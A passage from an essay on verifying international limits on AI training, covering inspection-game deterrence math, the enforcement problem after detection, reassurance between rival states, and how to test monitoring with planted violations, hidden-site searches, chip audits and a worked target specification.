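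L₂ could well be small for a very capable model. Other governments can seize chips, but they can't be sure of seizing every copy of a model, and the model may help its owner withstand sanctions. A model slightly above the limit wouldn't help in this way, so late punishment should still deter minor violations.

Avenhaus also models a violator whose gain grows steadily with the time it goes undetected. A thorough inspection at the end of the year finds every violation. If this is the only inspection, the penalty must exceed the gain from a full undetected year to deter the violator. Adding one perfect visit at midyear halves the penalty needed, because no violation can then go undetected for more than six months. Ignoring false alarms, if the added visit misses half of all violations, the penalty has to be two-thirds of the year's gain, and the best time for the visit is the end of April.

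AI training doesn't fit this model very well. A half-trained AI system is worth little, so nearly all the gain comes at the end. Finding the run on its last day still denies the violator most of what it wanted, if somebody can stop the run that day.

### Why inspectors should draw lots

A violator can choose when to cheat and will pick the moment when p is lowest, but the formulas so far treat p as a fixed property of the monitoring system. Inspection games are mathematical models of the contest between inspector and violator. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors under a nuclear test ban. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, survey the field that grew from such work.

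*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves the smallest version of Dresher's game, which has two periods and one inspection. Suppose a developer could complete a forbidden run in either of two months, and an inspector can visit only once. A visit during the run always detects it, and the developer knows when the visit has taken place. An undetected run gives the developer 1 and the inspector −1, and a detected run gives the developer −1 and the inspector 1. The table shows the inspector's payoff.

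| | Developer waits in month one | Developer trains in month one |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits in month one | −1 (no visit is left, so the developer trains safely in month two) | +1 |
| Inspector saves the visit | 0 (a visit in month two is certain, so the developer complies) | −1 |

As with visits on a fixed timetable, any predictable plan fails, so the inspector has to choose at random. Let x be the chance of a visit in month one. A developer that trains in month one can expect (1 − x) − x, or 1 − 2x. One that waits can expect x, the chance that the visit is already used up. The inspector leaves the developer nothing to exploit by making the two equal:

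1 − 2x = x, so x = 1/3

The same reasoning from the inspector's side shows that the developer trains in month one with a probability of one-third. In this equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own plan. The developer complies throughout in four cases out of nine, gets away with a forbidden run in another four, and gets caught in one.

The fixed number of visits accounts for much of the weakness in deterrence. In a longer game with twelve months, three visits and a punishment four times the gain, the developer can still expect 22% of the gain by von Stengel's formula. It only has to comply until the inspector has used all three visits, then train with no risk of inspection. There is a 22% chance that the visits run out before the last month.

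If the inspector instead draws lots every month, with a 25% chance of a visit however many have already taken place, the average is still three visits a year. But the developer now faces a 25% risk every month, which is above the 20% threshold, so cheating is never worthwhile. The inspector's workload would be uneven, with six or more visits in about one year in twenty. Von Stengel mentions an agreed overall frequency, with a public random draw, as a possible extension of his model. This scheme looks better than an annual quota for enforcing a training limit.

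### Why some cheating remains, and how an announcement helps

Ticket inspections show why the equilibrium usually includes some cheating. In Avenhaus's model of public transport, passengers are indifferent between paying and dodging when the fare equals the fine times the chance of a check. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60 (invented figures), the operator would check 5% of passengers. If everybody paid, checks would waste money, so the operator would cut them, and dodging would then be cheaper than paying. In equilibrium, the fines just cover the cost of the checks. If a check costs €1.50, that happens when 2.5% of passengers dodge the fare.

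In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that fines from fare dodgers brought in only about half of what the ticket inspectors cost. Avenhaus found that the frequency of checks was about right. He thinks one likely reason for the shortfall is that habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem if its visa applications or flight bookings revealed when a visit was coming.

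An inspector can do better by publicly committing to its strategy first, which game theorists call inspector leadership. The inspector announces only the probability of a visit and leaves the date to chance. A developer that knows this probability is just above the threshold has no reason to cheat.

In the two-month game, suppose that the inspector also dislikes catching a violator, because it means that the agreement has failed, and counts this as half as bad as missing one. Without an announcement, the inspector's expected loss is two-thirds. If it commits to the same one-third chance of a visit in month one, the developer complies as long as a visit remains, and the expected loss falls to one-third. (To break the tie, the inspector would announce slightly more than a third.)

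The commitment has to be binding, because an inspector who expects the developer to comply this month will think a visit pointless and be tempted to save it for later. Von Stengel imagines leaving the choice to a roulette wheel whose odds both sides can verify. A treaty could do this by fixing the probabilities in advance and having both sides watch the draw.

Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, find that announcing safeguards procedures in advance leads to legal behaviour under reasonable assumptions, even when false alarms are possible. The result depends on the violator's gains and losses, which the inspector has to estimate.

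### What a violator believes about its chances

Deterrence depends on what a potential violator believes the detection probability p to be, which may differ from its true value. Tyler (2024) reports that people's estimates of the risk of being caught often, though not always, affect how frequently they break rules. Potential violators must therefore know about a monitoring system for it to deter them, however good it is, and a poor system can deter them for as long as they overestimate its chance of detecting a violation.

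Mistaken beliefs about detection don't cancel out across many states. Suppose the probability of detection is 30% and the threshold for deterrence is 20%. States that overestimate the probability comply, as they would have with an accurate estimate, while those that believe it is below 20% cheat. The states that violate a limit will therefore tend to be those most overconfident about evading detection.

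Secrecy about methods could help, because a violator that can't estimate its risk may choose not to take it. If a state thinks p is equally likely to be 5% or 55%, the average is 30%, which is enough to deter it in this example. But if it can find out which figure is right, by spying on the inspectorate or trying a small violation first, it will cheat whenever the answer is 5%. Uncertainty therefore deters only while a violator can't easily resolve it. That is a reason to publish how often inspectors look and to keep secret where they will look next.

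### When the prize is a decisive advantage

A more serious problem is that G may be enormous. If the first state to build a superintelligence could dominate all others, success might be worth a hundred or a thousand times any punishment, and the threshold would rise to 99% or 99.9%. No known method of finding hidden clusters has a detection probability close to that.

The expected gain from a secret project is the value of success multiplied by the chance that the project works. If success is worth ten times the loss from being caught, but the project has only a 5% chance of achieving it, the expected gain is half the loss, and the detection probability needed to deter it falls from 91% to 33%. Secret projects are likely to have poor odds because they have few chips. They also have to stay hidden from start to finish, and any of their staff may inform on them, so the probability of detection,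 p, is higher for more ambitious projects.

A small violation, by contrast, such as a run just above the cap, will probably succeed and may be hard to detect, but it gains the violator little. The deterrence argument is weakest when a large gain takes little work, for instance if a state could finish a dangerous model within weeks by using stolen weights or training methods. In that case G is large, the chance of success is high and p is low.

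A government might also expect a rushed, secret project to lose control of the superintelligence it builds, in which case G is smaller than the word "decisive" suggests and may even be negative. But a government that believed this wouldn't need much deterring, so a limit mainly has to deter governments that don't.

### "After detection—what?"

Punishment has the worst historical record of any part of the argument. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) argues that the risk of detection won't deter violators unless they fear that the consequences will outweigh the gains. Iklé's 1961 article *After Detection—What?* made the question in its title famous. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) retraces the argument and compares it with what happened over the next forty years.

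Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response. Restorative measures bring back the situation that existed before the agreement, for example by resuming the banned activity. He summed up how this looks to a cheater as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A purely restorative response makes L zero in the inequality, so the threshold is 100% and nothing short of certain detection deters. If the only penalty for secret AI training is that everyone else resumes training, the violator risks very little.

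Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than before it cheated. Iklé thought they would deter better, but they require the injured country to spend more on defence and accept more military competition. It may also be unwilling to endanger policies that matter more to it. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly.

Roberts adds that countries rarely punish a violation that doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. Governments can also dispute the evidence to avoid acting on it. Many American allies stopped trusting US evidence after the Reagan administration failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia.

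A number makes the effect clearer. Let r be the chance that detection leads to any response at all, and suppose that without one the violator carries on and keeps its gain. The condition is then

p × r > G / (G + L)

If punishment would cost a violator four times what it stands to gain, and every detected violation is punished, the probability of detection has to exceed 20% to deter. If only half of detected violations are punished, it has to exceed 40%. If fewer than 20% are punished, even certain detection doesn't deter.

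Larger threats don't necessarily solve this, because they may be less believable. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China arrange for each to be able to destroy the other's AI chips if it accepts losing its own. A critique called *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, since radar can show incoming missiles, while the sign of a dangerous AI project would be closer to a verdict from experts who often disagree. The critic therefore doubts that either side would expect the other to destroy everything over such a verdict, and notes that the plan has no agreed procedures for settling disputes before that point.

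One of the scenario's authors replied that the two governments could handle disputes case by case, that even this would be a clear improvement on the present, and that the group would welcome a better design. This is a fair defence of the plan as a whole, but it doesn't make the threat more credible. By the formula above, if punishment follows only 0.5% of detected violations, a penalty worth 100 times the gain can't deter even when p is 100%. If punishment follows 90% of them, a penalty worth four times the gain deters once p exceeds about 22%.

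Iklé was too pessimistic in some respects. Roberts notes that by 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many of which had their own bodies for dealing with violations. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said sanctions played an important part in influencing its leaders. Enforcement may be easier for AI because the chip supply chain is concentrated, so a few countries could cut off a violator without waiting for a worldwide coalition. A cutoff would do much less harm to a state that makes its own chips.

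Early detection also makes punishment less important. If inspectors can have a run stopped before it finishes, the violator loses the gain even if no sanctions follow. But without sanctions, no penalty deters the violator from trying again, so a body that only stops runs must keep catching new attempts.

### Do governments decide like this?

A government is made up of people with different interests, who don't always decide by calculating expected values. A secret project may begin in a military agency whose head cares about its budget, and a leader who fears losing power may take risks that look absurd by that calculation.

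The inequality still applies when people don't calculate exactly, as long as a higher risk or a heavier penalty makes cheating less attractive to enough of the people whose cooperation the project needs. These people have their own gains and losses, so an engineer who would go to prison if the project failed, but get only a bonus if it succeeded, may refuse to join or may report it.

Governments seem to adapt to how visible they think they are. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) draw on three strategies from earlier research on nuclear weapons. A state can hedge by building up its abilities legally while putting off the decision to make a bomb. It can also hide its programme or sprint openly for the bomb. Allison and Herzog expect states to hide when detection looks weak and to hedge when it looks strong. A sudden improvement in detection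 could make a hiding state pause, give up or sprint.

Their model organises the argument using starting values they chose, so it isn't evidence that states behave this way. But it does show that the inequality leaves out the other options of a state deterred from secret training, such as doing research right up to the limit or leaving the agreement to train openly. A high p may prevent hidden violations but also make an open exit more likely.

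Arms control officials and political scientists have complained that inspection games always assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus answers that the assumption is unavoidable, because showing that compliance is a state's best choice requires working out what the state would get by cheating. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter from a 1996 book on verification, acknowledges that in practice inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases.

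### Certainty and severity

Most of the measured evidence on deterrence is about crime. In *Deterrence*, Nagin concludes from reviews of the research that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Durlauf and Nagin find very substantial evidence that certainty deters and little evidence that harsher punishment deters strongly. Tyler ranks the speed of punishment between certainty and severity. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), even draconian punishment is ineffective if criminals think they have only a slim chance of getting caught.

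In a simple expected-value calculation, doubling the probability of detection, p, also deters slightly more than doubling the loss from being caught. If cheating gains 1 when undetected and loses 4 when detected, and p is 10%, it is worth 0.5 on average. Doubling the loss lowers this to 0.1, while doubling p lowers it to zero because the cheater also keeps the gain less often. The studies of crime find a much bigger difference between the two, so expected value alone cannot explain it.

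The National Institute of Justice says that severe penalties deter poorly partly because criminals know little about the penalties for specific crimes. A government planning a secret training programme would presumably know which sanctions the agreement provides for, and has lawyers and diplomats to assess them. Severity may therefore matter more in deterring states than in deterring criminals.

A high probability of detection may also deter states less than it deters individuals. When police arrest somebody, a court system can impose at least some punishment. International agreements have no comparable system, so a state that is likely to be caught may still be unlikely to face consequences. Nagin's finding applies to societies where apprehension usually leads to punishment, so it doesn't answer Iklé's question.

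The findings apply better to individuals who take part in a violation. A middleman who diverts chips or a manager who falsifies a log faces ordinary courts, and is more like the people in Nagin's studies. More frequent checks would probably deter such people better than longer sentences would, at least where their own government enforces the law. If their government ordered the violation, it may protect them instead.

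### States that cheated

Iraq's secret nuclear programme is weak evidence that inspections fail to deter, even though the country was under inspection at the time. The programme relied on undeclared sites and foreign suppliers, as Allison and Herzog note, and inspectors then checked only what states had declared. Inspections therefore added almost nothing to p on the route Iraq used.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, and kept a secret weapons programme anyway. The treaty provided for a conference of its members every five years but had no inspectors. The United States, Britain and Russia set up a joint process to bring Russia into compliance only after revelations about the programme, as Roberts recounts. A ban without inspections relies entirely on intelligence services and informants to detect violations, and the Soviet leadership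 was evidently willing to risk being caught that way.

North Korea is the harder case for the theory, because the IAEA did detect its violation in the early 1990s. Other governments responded with sanctions and negotiations, which produced an agreement that was supposed to restore North Korea's compliance. North Korea nevertheless tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, more than ten years after the IAEA detected the violation.

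Iraq and the Soviet Union cheated where the chance of detection was low, as the inequality predicts, while North Korea is closer to what Iklé feared. These cases don't show how often inspections deterred a state that would otherwise have cheated, because deterred violations leave no record. Many states that complied may not have wanted the weapons. Roberts concludes from the same history that some states sign agreements intending to cheat, so a monitoring body can't treat a signature as evidence of goodwill.

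### Deterring one side and reassuring the other

Even if monitoring deters a state from cheating, its rivals have to believe that it is complying. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties would gain from cooperating but each has reason to cheat. Verification can make a deal possible by giving each side reliable information about what the other is doing. They cite the new ways of verifying missiles that eventually enabled the INF Treaty towards the end of the Cold War.

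Deterrence and reassurance can require different values of p. Suppose that one state initially believes there is a chance b that its rival is cheating, and that monitoring then finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the remaining probability of cheating is

b(1 − p) / [b(1 − p) + (1 − b)]

| Initial suspicion | After a clean result with p = 25% | p = 50% | p = 90% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
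| 10% | 7.7% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.75% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

If the punishment for a violation is four times the gain, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter it. But it would barely reassure a suspicious rival. When monitoring finds nothing, the rival's estimate of the probability of a violation falls only from 10% to 7.7%. If the rival would stay in the agreement only at 1% or less, the chance of detection has to be about 91%. That figure depends on how suspicious the rival is and how much a violation would hurt it, and not directly on what the violator stands to gain or lose.

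The rival's potential gains and losses from cheating matter indirectly, because a state that trusts the deterrence argument will be less suspicious to begin with. If it believes that its rival has much more to lose than to gain, it may initially put the chance of cheating at 1% instead of 10%. Even a modest detection probability p then leaves that estimate below 1% when monitoring finds nothing. But this belief is about the other government's private motives, which rivals tend to disagree about.

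Poor reassurance can also undermine deterrence, because a state that suspects its rival of secret training has another reason to cheat, which is to protect itself. Suppose it puts the chance of a secret project at 10% and would lose 20G if the rival succeeded. If its own secret project would prevent that loss, the project is worth an extra 2G, or 3G in total. With a punishment of 4G, the threshold rises from 20% to 3/7, or about 43%. A system with a p of 30% would therefore deter two trusting states but not two suspicious ones.

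Deterrence and reassurance also differ in who has to know about the monitoring. A spy inside a rival's AI programme reassures the government that runs the spy, but deters nobody if the rival doesn't know about it. An inspectorate that exaggerates its abilities may deter for a while, but it can't honestly reassure anyone. To achieve both, each side needs evidence about p that it can check for itself.

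## Testing whether monitoring meets its targets

A clean record is the easiest evidence to get, but it is weak evidence that a limit is holding, because a monitoring body that is bad at finding violations would have one too. If a body finds no violations in five years, its supporters will still say that the limit is holding and that governments can relax it.

Suppose nobody knows whether violations happen in half of all years or in one year in a hundred, or whether the monitoring finds 90% of them or 20%. Each of the four combinations starts with a probability of 25%. After five years without a detected violation, Bayes' rule gives:

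| Violations happen in | Monitoring finds | Chance of five years without a detection | Probability of this combination afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year in 100 | 90% | 96% | 37% |
| 1 year in 100 | 20% | 99% | 38% |
| every second year | 90% | 5% | 2% |
| every second year | 20% | 59% | 23% |

The clean record has nearly ruled out frequent cheating under good monitoring and left the other three combinations standing. The probability that violations are rare has risen from 50% to 75%, but the probability that the monitoring is good has fallen from 50% to 39%, because poor monitoring is more likely to find nothing. (If good monitoring also deters violations, the fall is smaller or may disappear.)

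To measure a detection probability, somebody has to know about violations that the inspectors don't know about, and the surest way to arrange this is to commit some deliberately.

### Planted violations

A small test team can arrange with the owner of a declared cluster to run forbidden training on a date that the inspectors don't know. The team records when each run starts and whether and when the inspectors find it. The share of runs they find estimates the detection probability, and the delays estimate the latency. To estimate the false alarm rate, the team also has to supervise clusters that do only permitted work, because an alarm at an ordinary site might be genuine.

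A run of 10²⁵ FLOP occupies 10,000 H100s for 29 days, so 59 full runs would take one such cluster nearly five years. The team can stop each run once the inspectors have found it, so a good system takes less computing time to test than a bad one. To avoid wasting the computation, an owner with permission to train a model could declare the training to the inspectors as customer service, with the test team's knowledge, and keep the model afterwards.

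The results will look too good if inspectors know that a trial is under way. An inspector who expects five planted runs this month will follow up every odd reading, whereas in an ordinary year inspectors get used to dismissing alarms. The team should therefore spread the planted runs thinly over a year or more of normal work.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed a contest along these lines in 2026. Each team, perhaps an AI company or a national AI institute, would get a cluster of less than a megawatt and make mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, which gives them a reason to try hard to cheat, or for proving that another team had broken one. But a megawatt powers only about 1,000 H100s, so the contest couldn't test signals that appear only in a large data center. Good opponents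 may also be scarce, since the institute estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification.

### Hiding a site and searching for it

To test detection of undeclared clusters, one team can hide a site and another can look for it. A small site doesn't need real chips, because electric heaters with the same power and cooling units would look much the same to a satellite or a utility. For a 10 MW site, it would be cheaper to find an owner who is already building a data center and keep its permits and announcements from the searchers. The exercise estimates latency and the detection probability for each size of site. If the searchers have to name addresses, it also gives a count of false alarms.

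These exercises mostly overstate how well searchers would do in a real case, because the searchers know that there is something to find and roughly where. The hiding team also can't order a utility to falsify its records or threaten an engineer who talks, as a government could. But the exercises understate the role of informants, who have little chance to report a shed full of heaters because it employs no AI engineers.

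With the manufacturer's consent, a team could also remove 80 chips from a shipment and measure how long the auditors take to notice.

Daley wants joint testing to begin before governments have settled their negotiating positions, perhaps as unofficial or parallel national exercises. Participants would measure what a system detects, how quickly it detects it and which secrets it leaks. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the nuclear test ban. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, with room for revision after each one.

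### Back-tests and audits

A back-test is cheaper than either kind of trial. Analysts start with data centers they know about from permits or company statements, apply the search method to old satellite images, and record which sites it finds and how early. If they have checked every building in the area, they can also count the false alarms.

The list of known sites used to test a detection method must come from a different source than the method itself uses. Epoch AI's map, which the Federation of American Scientists used in its study, would be a poor test for an image classifier because the map is itself partly based on images.

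Back-tests also leave out every site that nobody has found. Ecologists have the same problem when they count fish in a lake, so they catch fish twice and use the overlap between the catches to estimate the total. Suppose images reveal 60 sites and power records reveal 50, with 40 on both lists. Images have then found 80% of the sites in the power records. If they also found 80% of all sites, the total is 75, and five are on neither list. This estimate is too low if there are sites that neither method can detect. With 20 more sites of that kind, the total would be 95 and images would have found only 63% of them, but the two lists would not change.

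Audits start from the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking AI chips because rogue data centers look difficult to detect. Inspections of chip factories could establish how many chips they produced and of what kind, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Auditors could then draw serial numbers at random from the factory records and ask to see each chip. If they draw n chips and find them all, they can be 95% confident that less than about 3/n of the stock is missing. For a stock of 20.2 million chips, Epoch's estimate of the world total, that means:

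| To show that fewer than this many are missing | Chips to check, with none missing |
|---|---|
| 80,000 | 760 |
| 10,000 | 6,050 |
| 1,000 | 60,500 |
| 80 | 756,000 |

An audit puts an upper bound on the number of hidden chips. Auditors can use it to estimate detection probability or latency only if someone staged a test diversion beforehand, and to estimate the false alarm rate only if they check whether each missing chip was lost innocently. The results can be misleading if factory records are incomplete or an owner presents a dummy chip with a copied serial number.

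The share of compute that monitoring covers is different from the probability that it detects a violation. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the AI Futures Project's plan, write that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centers that owners could declare. Inspectors would not necessarily find 99% of violations, because the remaining 1% of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, some 2,500 times as many as a violator needs to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP within a year.

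### How many trials are enough

If a system finds a share p of violations, it finds all n violations planted in a test with probability pⁿ. A perfect score shows with 95% confidence that p is at least 95% if a system with p at exactly 95% would have at most a 5% chance of achieving it. This requires 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so the test needs at least 59 planted violations. With the same confidence, finding all of 30 planted violations shows only that p is above about 90%.

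The table gives the number of trials needed at 95% confidence, depending on how many misses the rules allow.

| Detection probability to show | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Allowing some misses makes a trial longer but less likely to fail a good system. A system that finds 99% of violations has only a 55% chance of catching 59 out of 59, but an 87% chance of missing at most two out of 124. The parties have to fix the number of allowed misses in advance and publish every trial. A system that finds exactly 95% of violations has about a 5% chance of passing each trial, so a body that runs the trial ten times and reports only the best result has a 40% chance of reporting a pass.

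A run that the inspectors find after the deadline should count as a miss, so that one trial tests both detection probability and latency. The planted runs also need to match the size and route in the target, since 59 hits on runs of 10²⁶ FLOP provide little evidence about runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. They also have to be reasonably independent, so the trial can't consist of 59 copies of the same run on one cluster in one week.

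How tightly a test can bound the false alarm rate depends on how much innocent operation it covers. If t site-years of innocent operation pass without a false alarm, the true rate is below about 3/t per site per year, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% per site per year therefore takes about 300 site-years without a false alarm, or three years at 100 supervised sites.

### An opponent who learns

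These statistics assume that real violations will resemble the planted ones, which is optimistic. Suppose testers know ten ways to disguise a training run, and the inspectors always catch nine and never the tenth. Testers who choose disguises at random will measure a detection probability of about 90%, but a violator who works out which one the inspectors miss will escape every time. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a milder version of this problem, scoring well on average on new disguises but only 43% on the worst kind.

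Cankaya's 2026 MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, points out that attackers can also build a replica of the monitoring system, test their methods on it in secret and use only the reliable ones. Evading detection is still hard, because an attack has to get past all the layers of defence at once, every time. But the inspectors' trial includes failed methods that a competent violator would already have discarded, and this alone makes the measured detection rate too high.

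The main reported figure should therefore be the detection rate for the method that the system catches least often, with enough runs of each method to estimate it. Testers should also keep inventing methods and count only the system's first encounter with each, before anyone has adjusted the system. If it catches 20 new methods out of 20, then with 95% confidence fewer than 14% of such methods would get through. That bound covers only methods that the same testers might think of, and a foreign intelligence service may think of others. A calculated worst case, like the limit that Kimpson and colleagues derived for computation hidden from a power meter, depends on its assumptions rather than on which methods the testers think of.

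There is little experience of testing against serious deception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a framework with four levels of assurance for AI audits. The framework's creators call the highest level, which includes destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring for active deception, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to get around technical monitoring, both on the chips and beside them, until much more research has been done, including pilot programmes and red teaming (tests in which specialists play the violator).

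Politicians will argue about how clever an opponent the tests should assume. Daley recalls that during the Cold War, opponents of a test ban stressed that a large underground cavity could muffle a nuclear explosion. The effect was real, but its importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side emphasised the ones that suited it. For AI, he wants the parties to agree on the assumed opponent's abilities before the tests start. Testers would disclose their funding, let others replicate the results and report confidence intervals. If publishing the methods would teach people to cheat, a panel that both sides trust would keep them secret and release the conclusions with their uncertainty.

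### Where nobody can run a trial

No exercise can reproduce a great power's secret programme over ten years, so some numbers must rest on judgment alone. The AI Futures Project's estimate that China could secretly obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute is better stated than most, because it includes a probability, conditions and a definition of detection. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the project says further work could significantly improve the analysis.

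Verbal estimates are harder to use. Harack and colleagues assess whether states could verify rules on data center computations. Their answer is "No" if the rules took effect today and "Yes" after five years of serious effort. These answers help in planning research, but a negotiator can't tell whether "Yes" means a detection probability of 60% or 99%.

Reports should show experts' individual estimates next to any average. If three experts put the chance of finding a hidden site at 10%, 50% and 90%, their average of 50% would meet a 40% target, even though one of them thinks the search would fail 90% of the time. Reports also should not combine judgments with measurements. A 95% detection probability from trials and a 50% guess belong in separate rows, so that readers don't mistake the guess for a finding.

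Trials can also help test the experts. Before each search exercise, the body could ask them for a range that they are 80% confident will contain the result. If about 80% of the results fall within their ranges, the body can place some trust in the ranges they give for cases it can't test. If only half do, it should widen the ranges for those cases considerably.

### Published targets

No proposal or field trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to set numerical targets for detection probability, latency and false accusations in AI monitoring, though governments may have unpublished ones. Scher and colleagues come closest to an operating rule. They would require chips to be powered off if verification can't provide "sufficient assurance" that the chips aren't doing prohibited work, but they don't put a number on "sufficient".

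Other authors also leave the target numbers open. Daley asks how large a run the monitoring must find, how quickly and with what probability, and regards the answers as political decisions that technical evidence can only inform. Cankaya wants evasion to be either very likely to fail or too small to matter, and asks readers what scale would matter. Cankaya also calls for tests that identify typical false positives and their sources. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of their automatic inspection triggers to later work. The nuclear inspectorate is not much further along on undeclared sites, where its targets, as Arno reports them, seem to concern how often it looks.

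### A worked specification

The targets in this example specification are illustrative. Suppose governments want to allow training to resume up to 10²⁵ FLOP. They require approval for every run above 10²³ FLOP and limit clusters to 10,000 H100-equivalents. An unapproved run on a cluster of the maximum size would exceed the approval threshold after seven hours and reach 10²⁵ FLOP after 29 days.

| | Declared clusters | Secret sites built after the agreement | Chips made before the agreement |
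|---|---|---|---|
| Significant violation | a run of 10²⁵ FLOP | a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents for such a run | 10,000 missing chips |
| Detection probability | 90% | 50% | no search can meet the deadline |
| Latency | 22 days | 10 months | accounting complete before training resumes |
| Evidence | 61 planted runs, at most two missed or late | 11 hidden 10 MW sites, at most two missed or late | 6,050 chips checked, none missing |

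The deadlines leave one week to stop a run in a declared cluster and three months to act against a secret site. A run counts as found only when the body has decided that a violation took place, which makes the 90% target much harder to meet than if an alarm were enough. If a case has to pass four stages, from the first alarm to the decision, each stage must let through more than 97% of real violations. The 50% target for detecting secret sites is enough to deter a state if the penalty reliably follows detection and is larger than what the state could gain.

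The target for false accusations is at most one in ten years across 1,000 sites. Testing this directly would take 30 years without a false accusation, so the body has to test the stages instead. If 100 supervised sites produce no more than six false alarms in a year, the full regime can expect fewer than 120 a year. The test team then feeds invented cases of innocent owners into each later stage. If the query clears all 29 of its cases, the inspection all 59 and the hearing all 29, these stages pass on at most about 10%, 5% and 10% of innocent cases respectively. The earlier example of an investigation in stages used these rates and produced one false accusation in about 17 years. The estimate holds only if the invented cases are as hard to clear as real ones, including sites that do secret military work.

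Given the public figures, training could not resume under this specification. In Epoch's count, 4.5 million of 20.2 million chips have no traced owner, so a random sample of 6,050 would include about 1,350 of them. Governments would first have to trace the owners of nearly all 4.5 million.

A pass would be valid for one year, since AI changes on cycles of 6 to 24 months by Andersson Sundén and colleagues' reckoning. If a later trial fails, the rule for tightening depends on how it failed:

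- If inspectors found the planted runs in declared clusters but too late, the maximum cluster size falls by half within a month. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP then takes 58 days, which leaves 51 days for detection. A system that finds 80% of runs within 22 days would find about 98% within 51, if its chance of success stays constant from day to day.
- If a disguise escaped completely, more time won't help. All training stops at the sites where that disguise would work, until the inspectors can detect it and have passed a new trial. If they can't within six months, the chips there go off, as in Scher and colleagues' draft.
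- If a search exercise or a chip audit fails, governments approve no new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP until a repeat succeeds. This doesn't make a hidden site easier to find, but it reduces what compliant states have at stake while they look.

These steps take effect automatically unless the parties agree otherwise, and only a complete new trial reverses them. Because the steps are automatic, states have a reason to manipulate the trials. A state that wants looser limits will prefer planted runs that are easy to find, while a state that wants its rival to stop will prefer runs that are impossible to find. Both sides should therefore design the planted runs together, and a random draw should decide which runs the test team uses.
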